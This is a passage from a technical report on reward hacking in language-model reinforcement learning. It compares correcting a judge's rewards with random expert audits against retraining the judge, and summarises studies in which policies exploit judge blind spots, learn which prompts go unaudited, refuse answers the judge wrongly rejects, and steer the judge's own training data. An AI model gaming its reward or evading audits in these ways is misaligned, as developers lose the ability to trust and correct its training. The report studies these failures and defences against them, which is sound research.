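When the developer audits whole groups, a group with k accepted outputs requires k labels, so the best audit probability is proportional to the expected size of the change in the group's advantages divided by √k. This favours groups with few accepted outputs, as in the run where Li and colleagues varied the audit probabilities to reduce variance.

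The rule is risky when the developer is too sure of the judge. If the developer assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance of error for some kind of output, the audit probability for that kind in the example is about 0.002, and a hack of that kind would get a reward of about −517 when caught. If the developer assumes no chance of error, the experts never check those outputs and the correction becomes biased. A minimum audit probability protects against both problems. Li and colleagues used a minimum of 0.1 for each group.

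### The outputs that teach a judge most

Labels improve a refit most when they change the judge's scores on many later outputs. Good candidates for auditing are outputs that the judge is uncertain about, that are unlike its training examples, or that several judges disagree on. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, the outputs it is uncertain about also have the largest expected residuals (e = 0.5 at a score of 0.5, compared with e = 0.3 at a score of 0.9), so many of the same audits are useful for both correcting rewards and refitting the judge.

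When experts are split on some kind of output, the residuals there stay large, so a correction keeps needing audits. A judge can learn from a modest number of labels that the right score is about 0.5, and more labels add little. A new kind of output adds little noise to the current update while it is rare, but labeling it early can prepare the judge for it before it becomes common.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, try to separate these two kinds of uncertainty. Their reward model compares two responses and measures how far the pair lies from its training data. Pairs beyond a chosen distance go to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that acts as the expensive judge. Pairs within that distance stay with the reward model even when the two responses are hard to rank, because a stronger judge may not rank them better.

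On RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 pairs with known preferences, the reward model alone was right on 87.3%. Sending the 274 most unfamiliar pairs to the strong judge raised accuracy to 89.2%, compared with 87.5% for 274 random pairs. Random selection needed 1,270 calls to reach 89.1%. The saving was smaller on the harder RM-Bench, where selection by uncertainty reached 76.6% with 3,188 calls and random selection reached 77.1% with 5,270.

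The selected pairs also took longer to judge. With 719 calls on RewardBench, the evaluation took 540 seconds when Xu and colleagues selected pairs by uncertainty and 361 seconds when they selected them at random. Human experts may also need more time for difficult outputs, and a count of labels would leave out that extra time.

Xu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 prompts. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 28.1% without the strong judge, 28.5% with about 20,500 random calls to that judge, and 29.8% with about 21,400 calls on uncertain pairs. These differences are small, and with fewer random calls the model did worse than with none.

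The experiment put the strong judge's verdicts straight into the advantages and did not train the reward model on them, so it does not test refitting. Xu and colleagues name retraining on those verdicts as an extension. The correction is also biased, because pairs below the threshold are never checked and any confident mistakes among them remain.

### Choosing comparisons for an online judge

Asghari and colleagues retrain the reward model on the labels they select. Their method generates 16 responses to each prompt and chooses two for a rater to compare. It uses 100 small networks that share the reward model's main body. Each network predicts how likely the rater is to prefer one response over the other, and the method selects the pair on which these predictions vary most. For a question about whether a text was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive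 sentiment.", and a choice between them would teach the model almost nothing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched an offline baseline whose reward model was trained once, on 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses. Periodic retraining and batch-by-batch updates on randomly chosen pairs of responses both beat the offline baseline, and the version that used selected comparisons did best. The tenfold saving therefore comes from fresh labels and frequent updates as well as from the choice of comparisons.

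The periodic baseline finished its first round after 25,600 comparisons, so the headline result at 20,000 does not measure how it compares with the online methods. The paper also projects that one million comparisons would be as effective as a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. This projection extends two fitted curves far beyond the data.

In the experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences rated responses from 9-billion-parameter policies in place of people. It sampled each choice from its estimated preference probabilities, which imitates some human inconsistency. The same model also calculated the final win rates, so a policy that learned its peculiarities would have had a higher win rate. The results are good evidence that online updates can save many labels when the rater is stable, but they do not show the same saving with human experts.

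Reddy M and Karmakar found that uncertainty can be a poor guide to what a judge should learn from. They trained judges to predict how well short programs would perform, then ran the programs to get the true results. They scored each judge by how good its selected programs were compared with those a perfect judge would select. Training on 300 labels for the programs that the current judge scored highest worked better than training on 3,000 labels for random programs. With 3,000 labels each, auditing the highest-scoring programs gave a score of 0.664, compared with 0.579 for random programs and 0.587 for programs on which a committee of models disagreed. The judge's worst mistakes were apparently among programs it was confident about.

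The advantage disappeared on real Python code, where 240 labels on the judge's own selections gave 0.144 and 720 random labels gave 0.170, a difference that chance could explain. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that the judge was too weak for its selections to be informative. The tenfold figure also comes from comparing the judge's selections with programs drawn at random. A policy in training already produces outputs that the judge tends to score highly, so auditing those outputs at random would capture some of the same benefit.

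### Buying labels where the advantage changes most

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, select labels by their effect on the policy update. Their automated signal is a majority vote rather than a judge. The model solves a mathematics problem several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. Each label gives the problem's true answer, so one label is enough to grade all of the model's solutions to that problem.

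The corrective advantage gap measures how much a label would change the group's advantages. It is the length of the difference between the advantages under the true answer and those under the vote. Suppose 5 of 8 outputs agree on an answer. If that answer is right, the gap is 0. If no output is right, all the true advantages are zero and the gap is about 2.8. If the other 3 outputs are right, the vote rewards every wrong output and penalises every right one, and the gap is about 5.7.

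The same quantity determines the noise of the group-level correction described earlier. If a group is audited with probability q, the variance of the correction's advantages, summed over the group, is ((1 − q)/q) times the square of the gap. The best q is therefore proportional to the expected size of the gap, if auditing each group takes one label and the gradients have similar lengths.

Nobody can calculate the gap before buying the label, so the method, CARE, predicts it with two small classifiers. Their inputs are the distribution of answers, the response lengths and the model's internal activations. One classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right, and CARE trains on that answer for the groups where it seems most likely to be right. The other predicts the gap for the remaining groups. CARE buys labels for the groups with the largest predicted gaps and drops the rest from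 training. It also uses the new labels to retrain the classifiers.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model. "Uncertain votes" means groups whose answers were most spread out.

| Labels bought | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, uncertain votes | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
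| 20%, largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling at random gave almost no improvement, and labelling uncertain votes did little better. CARE achieved 55% to 88% of the improvement that training with all the labels gave over training with none. In a further test with the smallest model, it matched full labelling with 40% of the labels.

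However, CARE also did better than selection by the true gap, which CARE can only estimate, so its choice of labels can't explain the whole gain. The other methods kept training on the majority vote for every unlabeled group, including many votes that were wrong. When Wang and colleagues removed those groups, the other methods improved. Much of CARE's advantage may come from discarding unreliable rewards, which requires no labels. The choice of labels still contributed, since accuracy fell when CARE picked at random among the groups it flagged as unreliable.

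### No direct comparison at an equal number of labels

No known experiment compares retraining the judge with correcting its rewards using the same number of labels. Li and colleagues compared several corrections at similar numbers of labels but kept the judge fixed in every run. Asghari and colleagues compared ways of retraining a reward model, but none of their methods corrected the reward.

Reddy M and Karmakar provide the closest evidence on retraining the judge, using a reward model that scores code during GRPO training. When they left the reward model fixed, its scores rose while the true reward, from running the code, fell by 90%. When they retrained it on test results for 10% of the outputs, the policy ended with six times as much true reward as with the fixed model. It also did better than a policy whose reward model was trained on the same number of labels from a language-model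 judge. This shows that reliable labels help when retraining the reward model, but using the same test results to correct rewards might have done better or worse.

A direct test would start one run of each method from the same policy and judge, give both the same number of labels, and measure true quality on new prompts. The label count would have to include any labels the developer uses to choose audit probabilities or check the new judge. The test would also have to vary how many kinds of hack the policy can find, because retraining the judge has the advantage when there is one common hack, while a hundred rare ones favour correcting rewards.

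## What a policy can exploit under each use

Under reward correction with random audits, a policy gains nothing on average by fooling the judge. This conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Every output has a known chance of an audit, and that chance is above zero.
2. The policy cannot tell in advance which outputs the experts will check.
3. The reward enters the update linearly.
4. The expert's label is right.

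The first two premises make each output's average reward equal its label. A policy that produces output o with probability π(o) therefore earns on average the sum of π(o) · y(o), which does not contain the judge's score. The third premise extends this result to the average update. The fourth ensures that a hack earns 0 on average, like any other wrong output. If the policy in the running example turned 100 of its 400 rejected outputs into hacks, the judge's mean score would rise from 0.6 to 0.7, but the mean corrected reward would still average 0.5.

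A refit offers no such guarantee, because the policy can gain from every fault the judge still has.

### Audits that the policy can predict

Suppose a developer picks 5% of the training prompts at the start of a run, and the experts check every output on those prompts only. Before the pick, each output has an audit probability of 0.05, so the developer divides each correction by 0.05. After the pick, a hack always earns −19 on an audited prompt and 1 on any other prompt. A policy that learns which prompts are not audited can limit its hacks to those and earn 1 each time.

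Policies can memorise such arbitrary lists. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted a wrong answer whenever a scrambled number computed from the question and answer fell in a fixed 35% of the possible values. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on the training questions but only 35% to 36% on new questions, because the policy had learned which wrong answers were accepted for individual training questions.

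To prevent this, the developer can draw a new audit sample at every step, after the policy has produced its outputs. The policy then gains nothing from learning the audit probability. For example, if it learns that experts check half of all outputs containing a test function, a hack containing a test function still earns 0 on average.

No known experiment tests whether a policy can learn to predict audits, but a fixed audit rule can fail even if the policy predicts nothing. In one LeetCode run by Li and colleagues, the strong check covered only the eight groups with the fewest accepted outputs, and a caught hack received the same reward as an ordinary failure. In runs with this mild penalty, hacking spread, and the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 of 16 outputs accepted rose from about half to over 80%. The eight groups then contained no more hacks than eight random ones. As a hack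 spreads, it raises the number of accepted outputs in its groups, so they no longer rank among the eight that are checked.

A larger penalty postponed the problem. With a budget to audit a tenth of the accepted outputs and a reward of −11.5 for caught hacks, the low-pass design reduced hacks to 2.0% of outputs around steps 16 to 20. Hacks rose again to 10.2% in the last five steps, and to 44.9% within ten steps when Li and colleagues continued the run. The unbiased group-level correction, with the same budget, ended at 0.82%. Each result comes from a single run, but the difference is what one would expect from the first premise, since the correction gives every group some chance of an audit.

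### Penalties that the training code limits

The third premise fails when the training code clips rewards or divides them by the group's standard deviation, as earlier sections explained. If the code raises every reward below −10 to −10, a hack in the running example averages 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 instead of 0. Rarer audits need larger penalties, so a given limit raises a hack's average reward by more. With p = 0.01, a caught hack should receive −99, and a limit of −19 leaves hacks with an average reward of 0.80.

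If such numbers are too large, a developer can divide all rewards by the same constant. This keeps the order and ratios of the average rewards, so the average reward for a hack is still as low as for any other wrong output.

### Faults too rare to catch

The no-gain argument applies to the average over many possible audit draws, but a training run gets only one draw. With p = 0.05, a hack that appears 50 times in a run has an 8% chance of going unaudited, and one that appears 100 times has a 0.6% chance. A hack is therefore likely to go unaudited for long only if the policy seldom uses it.

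A policy could also use many unrelated hacks, each only once or twice. Experts would still catch one in twenty, but most of the hacks would never be penalized. In Yue and Vance's experiments, rewarding such isolated errors had little effect beyond the training questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points on new questions. Errors of form did carry over, and in all eight runs a model trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions.

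So the hacks most likely to escape random audits may also be the ones that transfer least, at least for short factual answers. A hack tied to a rare kind of prompt is an exception. If only one training prompt in 10,000 allows it, the experts may never see it, but that kind of prompt may be common in deployment. Random audits sample prompts in the same proportions as training, so they give no extra protection against faults that matter more elsewhere.

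### Correct outputs that the judge rejects

When experts check only accepted outputs, the first premise fails for every rejected output. In Yue and Vance's setup, a correct answer that the judge rejected earned 0 and "I don't know" earned 0.5, so the policy gained by refusing to answer. If experts instead audited a random sample of all outputs, the correct answer would earn 1 on average, twice the reward for refusing.

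Very few wrong rejections can be enough to make a model refuse questions it could answer before. The loss of former-state capitals described at the start of this report depended on twelve training answers. Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed copy of another judge's rejections and set the verdicts on these twelve answers by hand. The table shows how many capitals two models then refused to name, out of those they had known.

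| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama-3.1-8B refuses | Qwen2.5-7B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The judge in the original run gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 0.96 chance of being right, but rejected it because its strict setting accepted only answers scored above 0.98. A majority vote of five judges at the same strictness still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two models lost 85% and 95% of the category.

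The usual training statistics don't show such a loss. Across judges, the trained models withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections and matched for how often they abstained. The judges changed which answers the models withheld, while the total stayed about the same.

Even audits of rejected outputs have to come early. Each run produced 30,720 outputs, about 450 of them on the eleven questions where the judge rejected correct answers. If the policy had kept answering those questions, random audits at p = 0.05 would have checked about 23 of the answers. But as the policy learned to refuse, it began to output "I don't know", which the judge and an expert would both score at 0.5. The residual is then zero, so the audits provide no evidence, for either a correction or a refit, that the policy once gave a correct answer.

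In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, consistent false rejections only delayed learning, perhaps because the policy could rephrase its answer and still give the right number. A policy asked for the capital of the Ottoman Empire has no other correct answer to switch to.

Audits of accepted outputs can show improvement while the policy gets worse. Moya and colleagues write total correctness as the share of accepted outputs, minus the share of hacks, plus the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects. Suppose the judge still accepts 60% of outputs, hacks fall from 10% to 5%, and wrongly rejected outputs fall from 10% to 2% because the policy produces fewer of them. The experts see accepted correct outputs rise from 50% to 55%, but total correctness falls from 60% to 57%.

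Yue and Vance recommend checking the judge before training starts. The developer collects answers that the untrained model gives with high agreement, or a sample that someone has confirmed to be right. The developer then has the judge score them and counts the rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most of the answers to one kind of question, the policy will probably stop giving those answers.

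### Errors in the expert's label

Under reward correction, a hack that always fools the expert keeps its full reward, so training favours it over hacks that experts recognise. Li and colleagues warn that a strong check with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots, and cite earlier experiments in which models trained against a monitor exploited its weaknesses.

A refit has the same problem and spreads it further, because the judge learns the expert's mistake from a few labels and applies it to outputs experts haven't seen. Random mistakes are less serious. If experts mislabel a tenth of all outputs at random, hacks earn 0.1 on average under a correction and correct outputs earn 0.9, so correct outputs still earn more. A refitted judge can average such mistakes over many similar outputs, while a correction adds each one to the policy's reward as noise.

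Yue and Vance used answer keys in place of a judge, and their results show the effects of consistent labeling mistakes. On one of their three question sets, the key rejected between 37% and 39% of the right answers because they did not match its short reference strings. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on this key, refused 70% of new questions and ended with a slightly lower true reward than before training. In four of six runs, Qwen2.5-7B answered "I don't know" to every question. When Yue and Vance blocked that reply, those four models were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

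With human experts, the policy may also influence the labels they give. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe two possibilities raised in the debate about this kind of training. A policy may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, or it may have an incentive to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. Selecting audits at random prevents neither, because both act through the expert after the selection is made.

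A developer with a still better check, such as a panel of experts with more time, can apply the correction a second time. If the panel reviews a fifth of the audits at random, its label y₂ replaces the expert's label y by

y + 5(y₂ − y)

in those cases. A hack that fools the judge and the expert but not the panel then earns 1 + 20 · (−5) = −99 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0. The price is a great deal of noise, and the policy can still exploit whatever the panel misses.

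### New blind spots after a refit

Retraining a judge on known faults does not protect it against other faults. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The judge was a reward model fitted to preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. The scores it gave kept rising during training, while the trained model's results on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the replies began with "Okay". In a second task, story writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

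The Dynalize method leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and may add to a list one new undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller language model then checks every output for all the listed behaviours, and each one it finds lowers that output's reward by 0.5. A behaviour is removed from the list when the policy no longer shows it.

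In counselling, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model using the 20 behaviours the method had listed. They paired replies to the same patient message. The preferred reply showed none of the listed behaviours and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, and the rejected reply showed at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a policy on the new reward model. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the hacks Dynalize found this time were different.

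This result is a warning about targeted repairs but weak evidence about expert audits, because no expert labelled the new pairs. A language model decided which replies showed a fault, and the old reward model decided which of the others were good. Any fault missing from the list could therefore appear in the preferred replies, and retraining would then have strengthened it. Experts might have noticed some of these faults, though the work also cites a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating model replies with a shared rubric.

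The new hacks may exploit weaknesses that the old reward model also had, but that its policy did not exploit because easier hacks were available. Scoring the new hacks with the old reward model would show whether it shared those weaknesses. In either case, the developers could not have detected the problem with the standard accuracy test, since the old reward model chose the right reply in 78.5% of test pairs and the new one in 78.6%.

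Penalties during training worked better. The table compares the original reward model with and without them.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Story writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Story writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The same language model wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. But a different grader, Kimi-K3, also gave the policy trained with penalties the higher score, 4.06 to 3.54 at the last step. Penalties also helped when used with the retrained reward model.

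Like a reward correction, Dynalize changes the reward and leaves the judge unchanged. It does not guarantee unbiasedness, because the size of the penalty is arbitrary and no expert confirms the faults. It can respond to a behaviour only after that behaviour has appeared in several of the sampled outputs. Its advantage over random audits is that one described fault lowers the reward of every output in which the smaller model finds it.

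### A policy that shapes its judge's training data

Refitting the judge also gives the policy some influence over it, because the policy produces the outputs that the experts label. The policy has no such influence over a fixed judge. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses what happens when training ignores this influence. It treats each round as a game in which the policy moves first and the judge responds by fitting itself to labels on the policy's outputs.

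If the policy took the judge's response into account, it would maximise

f(o) + g · I(o).

I(o), the influence of output o, is the shift in the judge's parameters when o gets slightly more weight in the judge's training data. The vector g is the direction in which changing those parameters raises the average score of the policy's outputs. Their product, the steering term, is positive when training the judge on o would raise the policy's future scores and negative when it would lower them.

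Ordinary training follows only f(o). Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can lead to alignment collapse, a loop in which the policy exploits the judge's blind spots and retraining on the resulting outputs strengthens the same errors. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds the steering term back to the reward. The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large judge, so they keep only the effect of training on an output on that output's own score. When the judge minimises the squared difference between score and label, the reward becomes

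f + γ‖∇f‖²(y − f),

where ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the judge's parameters and γ sets the strength. A hack with a score of 1 and a label of 0 loses γ‖∇f‖², and an output with the right score loses nothing. The term contains the same residual as the reward correction, with γ‖∇f‖² in place of Z/p. But it needs a label for every output, and a developer who has one could use the labels as the reward and do without the judge.

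A second version avoids these labels by comparing the judge's scores before and after the latest update. If an output's score has just fallen, the method subtracts a penalty, on the assumption that the score is still too high, and if it has just risen, the method adds a bonus. Experts are still needed to train the judge, but not to label each output the policy is considering.

The simplest simulation by Gauthier and colleagues suggests why true labels can strengthen an error, even though training on a hack with the label 0 should lower the hack's score. A policy outputs 50 numbers, of which only three affect the true quality. The judge multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. When an output is better than its score, the update increases the contribution of every number in it, including the 47 irrelevant ones. The policy can then raise its score by making the irrelevant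 numbers larger. More labels will not remove the error, because the true quality peaks when each of the three relevant numbers equals 2, and a weighted sum cannot represent such a peak.

Further tests support this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network and averaged the results over five runs. The judge led the policy away from the best output when the network had two layers of 32 units, but this collapse largely disappeared with two layers of 256 units. In these experiments, collapse was mainly a danger for judges too small to represent the truth. A larger judge may still have the separate problem of delay, where it corrects each error only after the policy has moved on to another.

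In the language-model experiment, the policy was Llama-3.2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters. A frozen copy of the same model supplied the "true" preferences, so no human expert took part. The judge was DeBERTa-v3-base, an older language model, and training changed only its final scoring layer. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight replies, the method selected one, and the policy learned to imitate it. Standard training selected the reply with the highest score.

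A separate model compared the resulting policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat standard training in 63.2% of comparisons, and the version without that access won 54.6%. The version without access tied with standard training on 374 questions. If each tie counts as half a win, the rates are 61.3% and 52.5%.

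The advantage without access is small, and its significance test (p = 0.029) covers variation between questions, not between training runs. The larger advantage could come as much from the additional preference information as from foresight. A judge that can change only its last layer also has limited room to learn, and the simulations collapsed under that condition. The win rates show that the penalties helped in this setting, but not that standard training collapsed or that a developer who retrains a whole judge would see the same benefit.

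Foresight could do harm if the expert's labels were wrong. If the judge rejects a wrong output but the expert accepts it, then f = 0 and y = 1. The added term is then positive and rewards the policy for producing outputs that train the judge to make the same mistake as the expert.

### Old blind spots that return

Once a refit teaches the judge to reject a hack, the policy produces the hack less often. The experts then label fewer examples of it, which leaves fewer for later refits to learn from. Suppose the hack has fallen to 0.1% of outputs, or one per step, and the developer refits the judge on the labels from the last 20 steps. Those 1,000 labels include about one example of the hack. If this refit makes the judge stop rejecting the hack, the policy will again be rewarded for it. At the growth rate assumed in the delay example, the hack would return to 1% of outputs after about 23 steps.

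No known experiment has tracked a particular hack through such a cycle. The closest evidence comes from the small neural-network judge of Gauthier and colleagues, which received five newly labelled outputs in each of 4,000 rounds. When the judge trained on only the most recent 1, 50 or 500 outputs, using more of them did not consistently prevent collapse. When it trained on all the earlier outputs, the policy came close to the best result with a judge of the same size. The experiment measured the policy's final quality, so the improvement could also have come from having more data, and the judge may never have returned to a fault it had once corrected.

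In the language-model experiments of Wolf and colleagues, judges also did better when they kept the labels from all rounds. Their most reliable design restarted the policy in every round. This tests whether the judge can still catch old hacks, because a fresh policy can try hacks that the previous policy had stopped using. A judge whose recent labels all come from one well-trained policy may score that policy's outputs accurately but fail on a new policy's outputs.

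A reward correction cannot lose a distinction in this way, because the judge never learned it. But if the developer stops the audits once hacking has disappeared, the hack earns full reward again from the next step.

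## Using the same audits for correction and retraining

Retraining the judge and correcting its rewards complement each other. A better judge leaves smaller residuals, which makes the correction less noisy, and the correction removes the errors that the retrained judge still makes. In the running example, suppose retraining makes the judge reject 80 of the 100 hacks but also 10 of the 500 correct outputs. The judge now accepts 510 outputs, so its mean score is 0.51, close to the true mean of 0.5. Without the correction, though, it would still give full reward to 20 hacks and no reward to 10 correct outputs.

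With audits at p = 0.05, the correction brings the average reward of each of these 30 outputs back to its label. Each adds a variance of 19, so the standard deviation of the batch mean is √(19 · 30)/1,000 = 0.024, compared with 0.044 before the refit. With the old judge, the developer would need about 149 labels per step instead of 50 to get the noise that low. If the refit instead leaves the judge with 150 errors, the standard deviation rises to 0.053, but the average reward is still right.

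The correction also protects the policy while the judge is still learning, because a new hack has an average reward of 0 from the first step. Producing outputs that steer the judge doesn't raise the policy's average reward, because that average equals the label under any judge.

No known experiment has trained a language model with both a refit judge and an unbiased correction. Cai and colleagues came closest, using the same second opinions on rejected answers for two purposes. The benefit varied between models and benchmarks when they only reversed individual rejections, but results improved in 22 of 24 comparisons when they also estimated the judge's error rate and corrected the gradient. They left the judge unchanged, which avoided a problem that arises when the same labels both train a judge and correct it.

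### When the judge memorises the audited labels

Suppose a developer retrains the judge on expert labels for 50 outputs, then uses the same labels to correct the new judge's rewards. If the judge has memorised the labels without learning anything general, it gives the 5 audited hacks a score of 0, which leaves them with no residual, but still gives the other 95 hacks a score of 1. The correction is then zero everywhere, and those 95 hacks keep their full reward. The mean reward is 0.595, the same as if the developer had overwritten the judge's scores with the labels.

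The usual checks would not detect this failure. The judge agrees with the expert on every audited output, so estimates of the judge's error rate and the correction's noise from those outputs are both zero.

Partial memorisation does partial damage. If retraining moves the scores of audited outputs a fraction m of the way to their labels and leaves all other scores alone, an audited hack gets a reward of −19(1 − m). The average reward of a hack is then

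0.95 − 0.05 · 19(1 − m) = 0.95m.

A judge that has half memorised its audits therefore gives hacks an average of about 0.48.

Even a very simple refit is slightly biased in this way. In the earlier case, 100 hacks and 100 correct outputs share a format, and the refit sets the format's single score to the average label of 10 audited outputs. Each audited output makes up a tenth of that average, so it pulls the score towards its own label and shrinks its residual. Hacks then earn about 0.05 on average and correct outputs about 0.95. The bias is small because the judge had only one number to fit. Training a large language model for many passes on 50 labels could remove most of the correction.

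### Correcting first and training afterwards

The simplest remedy is to use each label for correction before the judge learns from it. A training step then has this order:

1. The policy produces outputs, and the current judge scores them.
2. The developer draws the audit sample, and experts return the labels.
3. The developer corrects the rewards with the current judge's scores and updates the policy.
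4. The developer adds the new labels to the judge's training data and, if a refit is due, retrains it.
5. The resulting judge scores the next step's outputs.

To see that this stays unbiased, write H for everything already settled when the developer draws the audit sample. H includes all earlier audits and labels, the current policy, its outputs and the judge f, which learned only from earlier labels. Given H, the score and the label of each output are fixed, and only Z is random. The average reward given H is therefore

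f + (p/p)(y − f) = y.

This holds for every possible history, so it holds at every step, however the earlier labels changed the judge.

The errors of different steps are also uncorrelated. Let e₁ be the difference between reward and label for some output in an earlier step, and e₂ the same difference for an output in a later step. When the developer draws the later sample, e₁ is already part of H, and e₂ averages to zero given H, so the product e₁ · e₂ also averages to zero. The variances of the steps therefore add as they would with a fixed judge, even though the earlier audits affected the later judge.

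*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses this argument to estimate a fixed quantity, such as the average answer in a survey, while a model improves during data collection. The model predicts each new case using only earlier labels, and it is retrained each time a set number of new labels has accumulated. In a training run, the quantity to estimate changes with the policy. The proof shows that each update is right on average for the policy at that step, but not that the final policy is the one a full audit would have produced.

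The developer can also use earlier labels to set the audit probabilities, as long as those probabilities are fixed before the draw. Zrnic and Candès favor labeling cases where the current model seems uncertain, but by default they mix this rule equally with uniform sampling. With that mix, every output in the running example would have an audit probability of at least 0.025, so no residual would be multiplied by more than 40.

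In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu (2026) extends the approach by picking the next case to label from all those remaining, and proves that the estimate stays unbiased with a finite sample. On eight datasets, the new method was more efficient than the earlier sequential method in the vast majority of settings, but comparisons with simpler baselines, including uniform sampling, showed that the extra adaptation sometimes hurt.

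Correcting first means that a label cannot improve the judge until the next step. The order is easy to break by accident. The method of Asghari and colleagues updates the reward model on a batch before the policy trains on that batch, so adding a correction to it would cause the memorisation problem. Training several candidate judges and choosing the one with the smallest residuals on the current audits would cause the same problem, because the choice would depend on the labels used for the correction. If labels arrive late, the developer has to compute their residuals with a judge that has not yet trained on them.

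### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting lets the developer use the current step's labels for training without any judge scoring an output whose label it was trained on. The developer divides the outputs into folds and trains a separate judge for each fold, using new labels from the other folds only. With five folds, the running example has 200 outputs and 10 audits per fold. Each judge trains on the 40 new labels from the other four folds, along with all labels from earlier steps, and scores the 200 outputs in its own fold. The corrected reward for each output uses that judge's score, whether or not the output was audited.

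The average is right for the same reason as before. The judge for a fold depends on the audits in the other folds, so the draw within the fold is still random when the judge is fixed. A developer who wants exactly 50 audits can keep the audit probability at 0.05 by drawing 10 from each fold. With a single draw of 50 from all 1,000 outputs, the number of audits in four folds determines the number in the fifth, so the audit probability there may no longer be 0.05. Each GRPO group should also stay within one fold, so that a single judge scores all its outputs.

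In statistics, cross-fitting usually accompanies a correction. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) combines it with orthogonal formulas, in which small errors in a fitted model barely affect the average result. The corrected reward has a stronger property, since no error of the judge affects its average when p is known. In simulations in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), combining cross-fitting with an orthogonal formula was the most robust approach. Orthogonal formulas without cross-fitting often gave unreliable results, and cross-fitting without an orthogonal formula brought little benefit. By analogy, cross-fitting a judge does not make its scores safe to use without the correction.

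*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) applies cross-fitting to prediction-powered inference when no trained model exists yet. With the ten folds typically used, the estimate averages the ten models' predictions for the unlabelled cases and subtracts the average error on the held-out labels. Zrnic and Candès tested it by estimating the share of the Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015, using satellite images and 319 to 957 labels from field visits. Cross-fitting gave narrower confidence intervals than training on some of the labels and correcting with the rest. The intervals also varied less, because they depended less on an arbitrary split.

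Cross-fitting requires extra computation. *Machine learning for causal inference* (2020), which tests cross-fitted estimators in simulations, reports substantially longer run times from the repeated fitting. If the judge is a large language model, using five folds requires retraining it five times for one step. The extra computation is small if the developer retrains only a final scoring layer or a calibration curve. The benefit of cross-fitting shrinks during the run, since 40 new labels add little to 1,000 older ones. Cross-fitting is most useful at the start, when there are few earlier labels, or when a new hack has just appeared and the old labels contain no examples of it.

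### Reserved audits

A developer can also reserve some audits that no judge trains on. This is the easiest remedy to get right, but it leaves fewer labels for correction. If 30 of the 50 labels train the judge and 20 correct it, the audit probability for correction is 0.02 and each residual is multiplied by 50. With the refit judge's 30 errors, the standard deviation of the batch mean is √(49 · 30)/1,000 = 0.038, which is lower than the 0.044 for the old judge with all 50 labels. With only 10 reserved labels it would be 0.054, which is noisier than not refitting. The two approaches are equally noisy at about 16 reserved labels.

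| Use of 50 labels per step | Labels that correct the step | New labels behind the judge's scores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first, then train | 50 | 0 | The judge learns one step later |
| Cross-fitting with five folds | 50 | 40 | Five judges to train |
| Reserve 20 labels | 20 | 30 | A noisier correction |

Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, calculate how to divide n labels when each can do only one job. They assume that after training on s labels the variance of the residuals is a · s^(−α) + b, where b is the part that no amount of training removes. The noise of the corrected estimate is then proportional to

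(a · s^(−α) + b)/(n − s).

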